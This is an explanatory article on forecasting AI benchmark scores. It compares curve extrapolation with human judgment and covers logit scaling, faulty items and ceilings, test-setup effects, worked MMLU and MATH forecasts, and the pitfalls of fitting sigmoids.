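# Statistical extrapolation versus human judgment in predicting AI benchmark scores

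## The forecasting problem and the two ways of answering it

Benchmark forecasting means predicting how well the best artificial intelligence (AI) model will do on a particular test by a particular date. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so scores from different years can be compared. Some forecasters fit a curve to past scores, or to something that moves with them, such as the computing power used in training, and extrapolate from it. Others use their judgment to estimate the score from what they know about the test, the models and the developers' plans.

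In August 2021, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley asked paid forecasters to predict the best score any model would have reached by 30 June 2022 on MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The record at the time was 6.9%.

The forecasters had hardly any history to show how fast models would improve on the test. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) had introduced it only that March. The paper's best result came from a version of the language model GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and extra training on mathematics exercises. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger but without that training, scored 5.2%. Models had plenty of room to improve. Of six university students who tried 20 of the problems, one who disliked mathematics solved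 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

Some people need forecasts of benchmark scores because they have to act before the scores arrive. In 2024, OpenAI linked the benchmark SWE-bench Verified to its Preparedness Framework, which sorted dangerous capabilities into risk levels. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) described the ability to finish software engineering tasks autonomously as a key component of the Medium level for model autonomy. A developer with such a rule needs to know some months ahead when its models will reach a given risk level, because safeguards take time to build. *Cybench* (Zhang et al., 2024) notes that policymakers have a similar interest in hacking ability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) argues more broadly that society needs warning of when AI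 agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, will reach critical thresholds. A researcher about to spend a year building a new test would also like to know whether it will still be hard when it is finished.

A correct forecast of a benchmark score can still mislead people about what the score will mean in practice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that benchmark tasks in AI research tend to be "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real research involves millions of lines of code. A high score on such a benchmark therefore does not show that AI can do real research.

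### What the forecast is about

Forecasters usually predict the frontier score, which is the best score any eligible model has reached on the benchmark by a given date. A model is on the frontier if no model released earlier scored higher. The question's writer decides which models are eligible, including whether unreleased ones count. Earlier work had predicted the average model's score, but Pimpale and colleagues forecast the frontier because the best model determines what people can automate and is the most likely source of new risks.

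A frontier score is the highest score published so far, so it does not fall. It stays flat for weeks or months, then jumps when somebody publishes a better result. Moving a forecast's deadline from the day before a big release to the day after can therefore greatly change the correct answer. The size of each jump also depends on elicitation, the work that testers put into prompts, tools and test-time compute (the computing a model uses while answering) to get the model's best score.

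Resolution means accepting a final score as the answer to the forecasting question. Someone has to choose that score, because developers, outside testers and public leaderboards may all publish different scores for the same model.

### Rules and judgment

A mechanical forecast applies a rule fixed in advance to the data, with no case-by-case judgment. The term comes from psychology, where Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, use it for formulas, tables, computer programs and any other scheme that gives "precisely reproducible" predictions. The rule can be very crude. In Grove and Meehl's earliest example, from 1928, the sociologist Burgess predicted how Illinois prisoners would do on parole by tallying 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and type of offence, that experts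 thought favourable or unfavourable.

A person or a crowd makes a judgmental forecast by weighing evidence. That evidence may include trends, so judgmental forecasting can overlap with statistical extrapolation. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations that came with a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. Some respondents had started from past rates of improvement but extrapolated in different ways, so they got different numbers. Others said little more than that a test looked hard.

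It blurs from the other side as well, because curve fitters choose their curves. Hendrycks and colleagues made an extrapolation of their own in the MATH paper. Assuming that accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, they worked out that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, which they called impractical. The arithmetic is mechanical once the assumptions are in place. But somebody had to decide that model size was the thing to extrapolate, that the line should be straight, and that training methods would stay as they were. (The paper itself concluded that large strides would need new algorithms, and a curve drawn against size has no way of dating those.)

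A mechanical rule can use human opinion as data. Grove and Meehl classify a 1941 scale for predicting patients' responses to electroshock therapy as mechanical, although staff had to rate some of its 30 items by interpretation and its designer had set the weights by judgment. It counts as mechanical because nobody adjusts the rule for individual cases. By the same standard, a forecaster who fits three curves, looks at where each one ends up and keeps the one that seems sensible has made a judgmental forecast, even if software fitted the curves.

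Most forecasting outside AI combines statistical methods with human judgment. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, cites a survey of professional forecasters in which 16% relied only on judgment and 29% only on statistical methods. The other 55% combined the two or adjusted a statistical forecast by hand. An adjusted forecast counts as judgmental here because the final number depends on a person's assessment of the case.

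### A forecast is a distribution

The Berkeley group asked forecasters for a probability distribution over possible scores rather than a single number, and a scoring rule determined their pay.

The median of such a distribution is the score that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to land above or below. The forecaster gives the result a 10% chance of landing below the 10th percentile and a 10% chance of landing above the 90th, so the range between them is an 80% interval. A hypothetical forecast for MATH might have a median of 15%, a 10th percentile of 9% and a 90th percentile of 30%.

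That forecast is deliberately lopsided because the score could land much further above the median than below it. The record was already 6.9%, and a symmetric bell curve centred on 15%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, would put about a fifth of its probability on scores below that.

Prediction intervals computed directly from a fitted curve are often too narrow. According to *Choice under uncertainty*, this is because the calculation usually leaves out uncertainty about whether the statistical model is correct and whether the world will stay the same. Both uncertainties are large for a new benchmark, because several curves may fit its few scores equally well and a new way of training AI models can arrive at any time.

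Which part of the distribution matters depends on who is using it. The textbook's example is a baker who loses 10 cents on every bagel left over and $1.40 on every bagel short. The best plan is to bake enough to meet demand with 93% probability (1.40 / (1.40 + 0.10)), which takes many more bagels than the median forecast. Much the same reasoning applies to a safety team. Suppose being caught without a safeguard is nine times as bad as preparing one that turns out not to be needed yet. The same calculation then tells the team to prepare for the 90th percentile of the score, which it can't get from a forecast that gives only the median.

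The simplest forecast is the persistence forecast, which assumes that the latest score will not change. For MATH, this forecast was 6.9%. *Low-hanging fruit*, another chapter of the same textbook, recommends this "naive" forecast as a baseline for more complicated methods, and cites research across several businesses in which half of the forecasts failed to improve on it. A frontier score is a record and cannot fall, so its persistence forecast is either exactly right or too low. The forecast is easy to beat while scores are climbing quickly, and much harder when progress has stalled or the score is close to the ceiling, the highest score attainable in practice.

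### The logit scale

Percentages are awkward for drawing straight lines. A line that climbs ten points a year sooner or later passes 100%, and one more point means something different at 50% than it does at 95%. Forecasters therefore often convert a score s, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, into its logit:

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

The fraction in the brackets is the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. At 50% the odds are 1 and the logit is 0. At 60% the odds are 1.5 and the logit is 0.41. At 90% the odds are 9 and the logit is 2.197, and at 95% the odds are 19 and the logit is 2.944. Going from 90% to 95% therefore raises the logit by 0.75, nearly twice as much as going from 50% to 60%. This is reasonable, since a model that goes from 90% to 95% has halved its errors. The scale is symmetric around 50%, so going from 5% to 10% also raises the logit by 0.75.

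The sigmoid function does the reverse and turns a logit x back into a score:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A straight line on the logit scale becomes an S-shaped curve when the sigmoid converts it back to percentages. The table shows an imaginary benchmark that starts at 6.9% and gains 1 on the logit scale every year.

| Year | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.60 | 6.9% |
| 1 | −1.60 | 16.8% |
| 2 | −0.60 | 35.4% |
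| 3 | 0.40 | 59.8% |
| 4 | 1.40 | 80.2% |
| 5 | 2.40 | 91.7% |

The pace stays constant, but the score gains 10 points in the first year, 24 in the third and 11 in the fifth. Pimpale and colleagues forecast with this S-shaped curve, score = σ(ax + b), where x is the release date or another predictor, a sets the steepness and b shifts the curve left or right. People who forecast without fitting a curve may also assume this shape. Some respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analysed argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the "steep part of the s-curve".

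The choice of scale can greatly change a forecast, as the MATH extrapolation shows. The smallest GPT-2 model in the paper had 0.1 billion parameters and scored 5.4%, and the largest had 1.5 billion and scored 6.9%. A straight line in percentage points through those two results, against the logarithm of model size, reaches 40% at about 10^35 parameters, which is the paper's own figure. A straight line through the same results on the logit scale reaches 40% at about 10^19. A model of either size was far too large to build, so the paper's warning about relying on size alone holds either way. But the two estimates differ by a factor of 10^16, and two data points are too few to show which line is better.

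The plain sigmoid also assumes that scores can approach 100%, which is not true of every benchmark. The logit is undefined at 0% and 100%.

### The benchmarks that recur

Seven benchmarks supply most of the forecasts that anyone can now check against an answer.

- MATH has 12,500 competition problems, 5,000 of them set aside for testing, and a program marks each final answer by exact match.
- MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects at levels from elementary to professional, so a model that only guesses still scores well above zero.
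- SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and asks for working fixes; human annotators checked the selection, though the page for Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed".
- Cybench consists of 40 tasks from four professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants find and exploit weaknesses in computer programs.
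- RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, sets seven open-ended machine learning problems on a scale where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is a baseline set by human experts, so that scores above 1 are possible.
- OSWorld has 361 simple tasks on a computer desktop, such as adding page numbers to a document.
- FrontierMath, which OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI, contains extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* its designers aimed for less than a 1% chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics.

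## Deciding which score counts: ceilings, faulty items and test setups

In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra had two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports 100%, the first perfect score by any model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes a score of 70.3% from ARC Prize, the benchmark's maker. Both scores are correct, but the first run used a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and the second used the standard one. A forecast of 85% would have been 15 points too low for the first setup and about 15 points too high for the second.

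Switching to a better forecasting method may gain less than that. When Pimpale and colleagues tried six methods on past scores, the typical error ranged from 8 points for the best method to 20 for the worst. Forecasters therefore have to choose which score to predict before they forecast it.

### Guessing floors and ceilings

Few benchmarks use the whole range from 0% to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. If the answer key is wrong for one item in twenty, a model that knows everything scores about 95%. Forecasters can remove both effects by rescaling:

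s' = (s − c) / (u − c)

Here s is the raw score, c is the score from guessing and u is the ceiling. The result s' is the share of the attainable range that the model has covered. On this imaginary test, a raw score of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 50%, and a raw score of 88% becomes 90%.

The correction matters more for trends than for single scores. A rise from 60% to 88% in the raw score increases the logit by 1.59, but the same rise after rescaling, from 50% to 90%, increases it by 2.20. A trend fitted to the raw scores therefore understates the pace by more than a quarter. A forecaster who works with rescaled scores has to convert the result back, using s = c + (u − c)s', before comparing it with a published percentage.

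The number of answer options determines c. The ceiling is much harder to find because usually nobody knows how many items are faulty until strong models keep failing them.

### Faulty items

Epoch AI's early estimates of the error rate in FrontierMath were far too low. Epoch AI reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In October 2025, its article *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed a rate of 10% and called that conservative. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. The finished audit found errors in 42%, *The Epoch Brief* reported that June.

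The documentation for Epoch AI's capability index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one number, puts the share of faulty FrontierMath problems at 43% in Tiers 1–3 (the main set) and 40% in Tier 4 (research-level problems). Guessing gives almost no correct answers on FrontierMath, so c is 0 and the ceiling for Tiers 1–3 is about 57%. The raw score of 40.7% that settled the survey question for the end of 2025 then becomes 0.407 / 0.57 = 71%. The Epoch AI researcher who reviewed that survey had thought 75% was a reasonable forecast and later looked for mistakes in the reasoning, but 75% may have been close for the sound problems.

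Dividing by the ceiling assumes that models fail every faulty item and that those items would otherwise have been of average difficulty. Epoch AI's corrected version allows a rough check. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI fixed 135 problems and removed 12. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored about 35% on the old Tier 4, which rescales to 59%. It scored 72.5% on the corrected problems, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied that takes its figures from several leaderboards. Tier 4 now has only 41 private problems, so chance alone gives a score like this a standard error of about 7 points. Rescaling moved the score in the right direction, but it can't replace testing on corrected problems.

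Another way to look for a ceiling is to count the problems that at least one model has solved. In an October 2025 article, Epoch AI pooled all its runs and found that 165 of 290 problems (57%) had been solved at least once. It estimated that this share would level off below 70% however many times the models were rerun, and attributed most of the remainder to difficulty. The later audit found that 57% of these problems were sound, which suggests a simpler explanation, that the unsolved problems were mostly faulty. The exact match is probably partly luck, because a model can make the same mistake as an answer key, and some sound problems may have been too hard.

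Epoch AI had also projected a score of 70% for the first half of 2026. Models probably could not have reached that score on the old version, where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 50%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% in June.

Reviewers can also disagree about the error rate. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports the error rate that an outside check found in another very hard benchmark. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the test, then reviewed a biology, chemistry and health subset itself and put the rate at about 18%.

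On SWE-bench Verified, faulty items lower scores and leaked answers raise them. Epoch AI had estimated that 5–10% of items were faulty, and 87% of the problems had been solved at least once in its runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In one case, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

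Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the full 500. If no model could solve them, the ceiling would be about 84%. But models can pass a flawed test if they have seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for the software it was fixing. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test, and it stopped reporting them. Anyone forecasting the published score still has to predict the models' exposure to the test as well as their skill.

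RE-Bench scores are not percentages, and the benchmark's ceiling is an estimate. Pimpale and colleagues averaged the benchmark authors' estimates of the best achievable result on each task and got 1.67. Epoch AI averaged the seven maximums listed in the survey and got 1.82. The survey's final score of 1.13 is 68% of the first ceiling and 62% of the second. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, probably because they had not considered a maximum.

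### Setups and elicitation

Pimpale and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a deliberately simple setup with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. It solved about 33% of the problems. The best public setup known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Top setups typically allow more computation per problem and build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again.

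The paper therefore gave separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which were 33 points apart for January 2026. On Cybench, where people had put much less work into setups, the gap was 11 points. The high-elicitation forecast is closer to what most questions are about, but almost every score behind it comes from a different setup, so its trend partly reflects changes in the engineering around the models.

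Improving a test setup can make progress appear to jump. Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified setup in February 2026 and retested key models, and their scores rose significantly. Its default graph now leaves out the older results. Skipping a few problems matters much less. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, but leaving out the 16 that Epoch AI skips would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard by only 0.1 points.

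Two testers can also get very different results from the same model. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI's best figure was 18.7%. A comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* cites a wider gap for the smaller o3-mini, with 32% from OpenAI and 11% from Epoch AI. The 2025 survey gave forecasters OpenAI's figure for o3 as the starting point but took the final answer from Epoch AI's tests, so anyone who extrapolated from that starting point was combining scores from two different testers.

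The ARC-AGI-3 gap comes mostly from memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier model in the series, tested at six levels of reasoning effort, scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup and between 96.7% and 99.9% on the adapted one. The adapted runs also cost less.

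ARC Prize has good reasons for publishing both standard and adapted results. The standard setup tests all models under the same conditions, while the adapted one is closer to how a developer intends its model to work. But when the benchmark came out in March 2026, the official leaderboard excluded custom setups. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes one reason: with a hand-built setup, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the setup's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In September ARC Prize began listing adapted results as well, clearly labelled. This made a question written in the spring about "the top score on the leaderboard" ambiguous while it was still open.

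On MATH, the dispute was over scores achieved with a code interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs. The accepted record at the end of June 2023 was 69.6%. In August a paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a code interpreter. The tool makes many contest problems much easier, because a short program can try a thousand candidate answers. The benchmark's forecasting questions were meant to exclude such results, but the rule was in a comment under a related question from early 2022. A reader objected that nothing in the later question's own text ruled them out.

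### Partial and revised results

Even a carefully chosen score can change after people have started grading forecasts against it. Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the forecast's error. The test had also changed, so OSWorld scores from different months may not measure quite the same thing. An update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, about 10% of the instructions changed after that, and another 10% of tasks depend on live data from the web.

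The survey's answer for RE-Bench was 1.13, the best score available, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro got on five of the seven tasks. The maximum score differs by task, so the average ceiling for those five is between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which two tasks were left out. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, but nobody had published results for either.

### What developers choose to publish

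Developers decide which benchmarks to run, which settings to use and which results to announce. OpenAI says near the top of its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize published that score the same day alongside the standard score of 62.7%, as The Next Web points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had earlier reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol using two settings it chose itself, which beat Claude Opus 5's record of 30.2%. François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, saw a possible parity problem but accepted it "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

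The best score from several runs also partly reflects luck, especially on a small test. Using that score is not necessarily wrong. Epoch AI deliberately uses each model's highest score across settings in its index, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. But a forecaster should not compare such a maximum with an average of ordinary runs.

Missing results are harder to predict. Anthropic has often listed SWE-bench Verified first in its model announcements, while OpenAI no longer reports it at all. Many respondents to the 2025 survey expected developers not to publish high Cybench scores, since strong hacking ability invites scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason their median forecast was 20 points too low. Forecasters can include the probability that a score won't be published, and question writers can reduce the problem by naming an independent tester.

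### A checklist for question writers

"What will be the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of next year?" looks clear, but it leaves nearly everything above open. Before publishing such a question, its writer should:

- Name the version of the benchmark and the exact subset, and say whether corrected items replace the old ones.
- Say whether the answer is a raw percentage or a rescaled one. For a rescaled score, give c and u.
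- Choose whose results count, and which source wins if two disagree.
- List the permitted tools (code, calculator, web search) and any limits on attempts, tokens or cost. If the tester publishes several setups, pick one by name.
- Define the eligible models, including whether unreleased ones count and what happens if a model trained on the test items.
- Set the smallest share of items that a valid result must cover.
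- State whether the deadline applies to the model's release or to the score's publication, and fix a later date after which corrections no longer change the answer.
- Provide a fallback in case the tester stops testing or the best-known models never get a score.
- Give the current record as measured under these same rules, so that forecasters don't start from a number on another scale.

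## Extending a benchmark's own record over time

The simplest trend forecast uses only past record scores and their dates. The forecaster fits a curve to the records, extends it to the target date and reads off a score, without considering computing power or developers' plans. This assumes that whatever has raised the score so far will keep raising it at the same pace, though what counts as the same pace depends on the curve chosen.

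This method is crude but has some predictive value. Pimpale and colleagues tested it on past scores from six benchmarks, using a sigmoid with release date as the only input. The typical error was 12.5 points, compared with about 8 for their best method. Some of their test periods lasted only two months, so forecasts a year ahead will probably have larger errors.

### The procedure

1. Collect dated scores for one version of the benchmark and one kind of test setup. Use the same kind of date throughout, either the model's release or the score's publication.
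2. Sort the scores by date and keep only those that set a record.
3. Rescale them with s' = (s − c) / (u − c) if the guessing score c is above zero or the ceiling u is below 100%.
4. Choose a curve: a straight line, a straight line on the logit scale, or a sigmoid whose ceiling the data must supply.
5. Fit it by least squares, which means choosing the curve that makes the sum of the squared gaps between curve and scores as small as possible.
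6. Extend the curve to the deadline and undo the rescaling.
7. Attach an interval. If its lower end falls below the current record, raise it to the record.

The fit doesn't account for the time since the last record. If the curve is well above the current record on the day of the forecast, recent progress has been slower than the curve implies.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* uses nearly the same method for benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. It fits a sigmoid with a 90% interval and notes that the true uncertainty is larger. It treats a perfect score as the ceiling. Epoch AI reasons that faulty items should make little difference to the fit, since most of the scores lie below any plausible ceiling. That may be true of the fit, but the MATH example below shows how much the ceiling can affect the forecast.

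### What each curve assumes

A straight line through the scores is

s(t) = at + b

where t is the date in years, a is the number of points gained per year and b is the score at t = 0. The forecaster assumes that the benchmark will gain as many points next year as in an average past year.

A straight line on the logit scale is

ln(s' / (1 − s')) = at + b, or equivalently s' = σ(at + b)

Here the forecaster assumes that the yearly gain in the logit stays constant, which gives the familiar S-shape, and has to supply the ceiling. (Fitting a line to the logits and fitting the sigmoid directly to the scores give slightly different answers, because a miss of one point counts for more on the logit scale when the score is near 0% or 100%.)

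A sigmoid with a free ceiling is

s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, m is the date at which the score reaches half of L, and k sets the steepness. If L is fixed at 100%, this is the logit line again. If L is free, the forecaster is asking the past scores to reveal where progress will stop.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a reason to expect some kind of S-shape. It assumes that a model's score rises roughly linearly with its capability, except where the test is so hard that the model scores 0% or so easy that it scores 100%. Smoothing the two corners where the line meets these limits gives a sigmoid.

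The data are rarely enough to tell which curve is right. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted three curves to the records on five benchmarks, each with seven to ten points. The curves were a line, a logistic curve (the sigmoid above) and a Gompertz curve, a lopsided sigmoid that slows down more gradually than it speeds up. He compared them with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A lower score is better, and analysts usually treat a difference of less than about 2 as weak evidence for the lower-scoring curve.

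The three curves nearly tied on MMLU, at 25.9 for the logistic, 26.1 for the Gompertz and 27.0 for the straight line. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the line did much worse than either S-shaped curve. It did much better than both on MATH, although a rising line never levels off and so must eventually pass 100%. The Gompertz curve did best on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, but its ceiling was 104%, which is above the maximum possible score.

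### Two forecasts from July 2022

In July 2022, forecasters were predicting the best scores on MMLU and MATH for 30 June 2023. The calculations below use only results that were public by July 2022.

MMLU had three "few-shot" records, set by models that saw a few solved examples in the prompt but had no training on the task. GPT-3 scored 43.9% (22 July 2020), DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% (8 December 2021), and DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5% (29 March 2022). Counting from GPT-3's date, the records fall at 0, 1.38 and 1.68 years, and the deadline falls at 2.94 years.

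MMLU questions have four options, so c is 25%. Rescaling turns the three scores into 25.2%, 46.7% and 56.7%, with logits of −1.09, −0.13 and 0.27. The least-squares slope is

a = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where x stands for the logits and a bar marks an average. This comes to 0.77 a year. The average record has a date of 1.02 years and a logit of −0.32, so the forecast logit is −0.32 + 0.77 × (2.94 − 1.02) = 1.16. The sigmoid turns that into 76.1%, and undoing the rescaling gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.761 = 82.1%.

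MATH had only two records, 6.9% on 5 March 2021 and 50.3% on 30 June 2022, so a line passes through both exactly. Its answers are free-form, so the scores don't need rescaling to account for guessing.

| Benchmark | Curve | Pace per year | Forecast for 30 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Straight line | 13.3 points | 82.6% |
| MMLU | Logit line, raw scores | 0.55 | 79.3% |
| MMLU | Logit line, 25% guessing floor | 0.77 | 82.1% |
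| MATH | Straight line | 32.9 points | 83.2% |
| MATH | Logit line | 1.98 | 88.0% |

(The two MATH records are 15.8 months apart. Rounding that down to 15 raises the straight-line forecast to about 85%.)

The logit line gives a lower forecast than the straight line on MMLU because the record there was already past the halfway point, where the S-curve starts to flatten. It gives a higher forecast on MATH, since that record had only just reached halfway, where the S-curve is steepest. At the deadline, the MMLU record was 86.4%, slightly above all three forecasts, and the MATH record was 69.6%, far below both MATH forecasts.

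On MMLU, the choice of records mattered more than the choice of curve. The leaderboard also listed a score of 53.9% for a version of GPT-3 with extra training, under the same date as the few-shot result. Starting from that score would have flattened the line and lowered the forecast from 83% to 74%.

### Attaching an interval

For a straight line, whether through scores or logits, the standard prediction interval is

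forecast ± q · r · √(1 + 1/n + (T − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here n is the number of records and T is the deadline. The typical gap between the records and the line is r, the square root of the sum of the squared gaps divided by n − 2. The multiplier q comes from Student's t distribution, which gives wider intervals when there are few records. The last term under the root widens the interval as the deadline moves further from the data.

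For the MMLU logit line with a guessing floor, r is 0.12 and the square root is 1.90. With three records, q is 3.08 for an 80% interval. The logit is 1.16 ± 0.70, which converts to a range of 71% to 90%. For a 90% interval, q rises to 6.31 and the range widens to 57% to 95%. The lower end is below the 67.5% that Chinchilla had already scored, so step 7 of the procedure applies.

The formula gives no margin for MATH because a line through two points leaves no gaps to measure, and n − 2 is zero. The forecaster has to take a margin from elsewhere, for instance from the errors the same method made on other benchmarks over a similar period.

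Another way to get an interval is bootstrapping, which means resampling the data points at random with repeats allowed, refitting the curve, and doing this thousands of times. Pimpale and colleagues used 10,000 such samples to estimate when models would reach the human expert baseline on RE-Bench. Their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. It is this wide because the estimate rests on only a handful of frontier models.

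Neither calculation allows for the curve itself being wrong. The three curves differ by only about 3 points on MMLU, but they all assume a steady pace.

### Why early scores cannot reveal the ceiling

A sigmoid with a free ceiling looks like the most open-minded choice, because the forecaster doesn't have to say where progress will stop. In practice, it's usually the least reliable. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, trace the problem to the equation behind the curve:

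growth = k · (1 − s/L) · s

When the score s is small compared with the ceiling L, the bracket (1 − s/L) is close to 1 and L has almost no effect. At a score of 5%, the bracket is 0.95 for a ceiling of 100% and 0.90 for a ceiling of 50%. To tell the two ceilings apart, a forecaster would need to know the growth rate to within a few per cent.

The table compares two hypothetical benchmarks. Scores on one follow a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100%, and scores on the other follow a slightly steeper sigmoid with a ceiling of 50%.

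| Year | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| 3 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| 4 | 52.7% | 37.6% |
| 5 | 75.2% | 44.9% |
| 6 | 89.2% | 48.1% |

The curves are never more than 0.2 points apart up to year 2. A score of 5% on a 500-question test has a standard error of about 1 point from chance alone, so no method could tell from those three results which benchmark they came from, but four years later the scores are 41 points apart.

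The real records from 2022 have the same problem. MATH has only two results and a sigmoid has three unknowns, so infinitely many sigmoids pass exactly through them. The forecast for June 2023 is 59% if the ceiling is 60%, 68% if it is 70%, 75% if it is 80%, and 88% if it is 100%, as in the table of forecasts. Raising the ceiling from 60% to 100% also moves the estimated midpoint from November 2021 to June 2022.

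MMLU's record score rose by 16 points in the first 504 days and by 7.5 in the next 111, a sharper acceleration than any sigmoid starting from zero can produce. A program fitting a sigmoid to the three raw scores therefore raises the ceiling without limit. The result is an exponential curve that gives 91% for June 2023 and passes 100% that November. This curve fits the three points better than the straight line does.

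Sandberg and colleagues tested a milder case by simulation. They took a sigmoid with a ceiling of 1, drew five points from before its midpoint, added random noise of 0.05 and estimated the ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. The setup favored the method because the estimates started from the assumption that any ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, and the middle of that range is the right answer. They also note that a single run is far more uncertain than the average of 500.

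Sigmoids fitted before the true midpoint tend to place the midpoint too early, close to the present, and the ceiling too low, at about twice the current level. These are the same mistake, because a sigmoid at its midpoint has reached half its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues suggest reading such a ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect growth to slow abruptly.

A fit in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) has this pattern. The paper uses METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR had fitted an exponential curve to them. The paper fitted a sigmoid with a free ceiling to the 15 leading models and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, eight months earlier, with only three of the models released after that date. The sigmoid matched the existing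 points much more closely, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for the exponential. But it has an extra parameter, and the errors were compared on raw horizons, which favours the sigmoid because METR had fitted its curve to their logarithms.

Ge and colleagues made clear that they wanted to expose the fragility of exponential forecasts, not make a forecast of their own, and they have a point about that fragility. But the midpoint date of their own curve was fragile too. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, plots the next model released against their curve and puts the fit at the top of its list of sigmoids that people called too early. The list also includes solar power forecasts that wrongly predicted, every year, that growth would level off.

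The essay's default for people who know nothing about the process behind a trend is to expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Counting the present run of AI progress from 2019, the essay gives a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years. On a benchmark, the rule can apply only to the pace on the logit scale, because the score itself cannot exceed 100%.

That limit gives benchmark forecasters an advantage over people who predict oil production or epidemics. A benchmark's ceiling is at most 100%, and an audit of the test items may show how much lower it is. Forecasters should set the ceiling at that figure and fit only the curve's pace and midpoint. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb that predictions become reliable once a curve has passed a third of its ceiling, but they think the rule may be trustworthy only when the ceiling comes from independent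 evidence.

### Persistence, smoothing and damped trends

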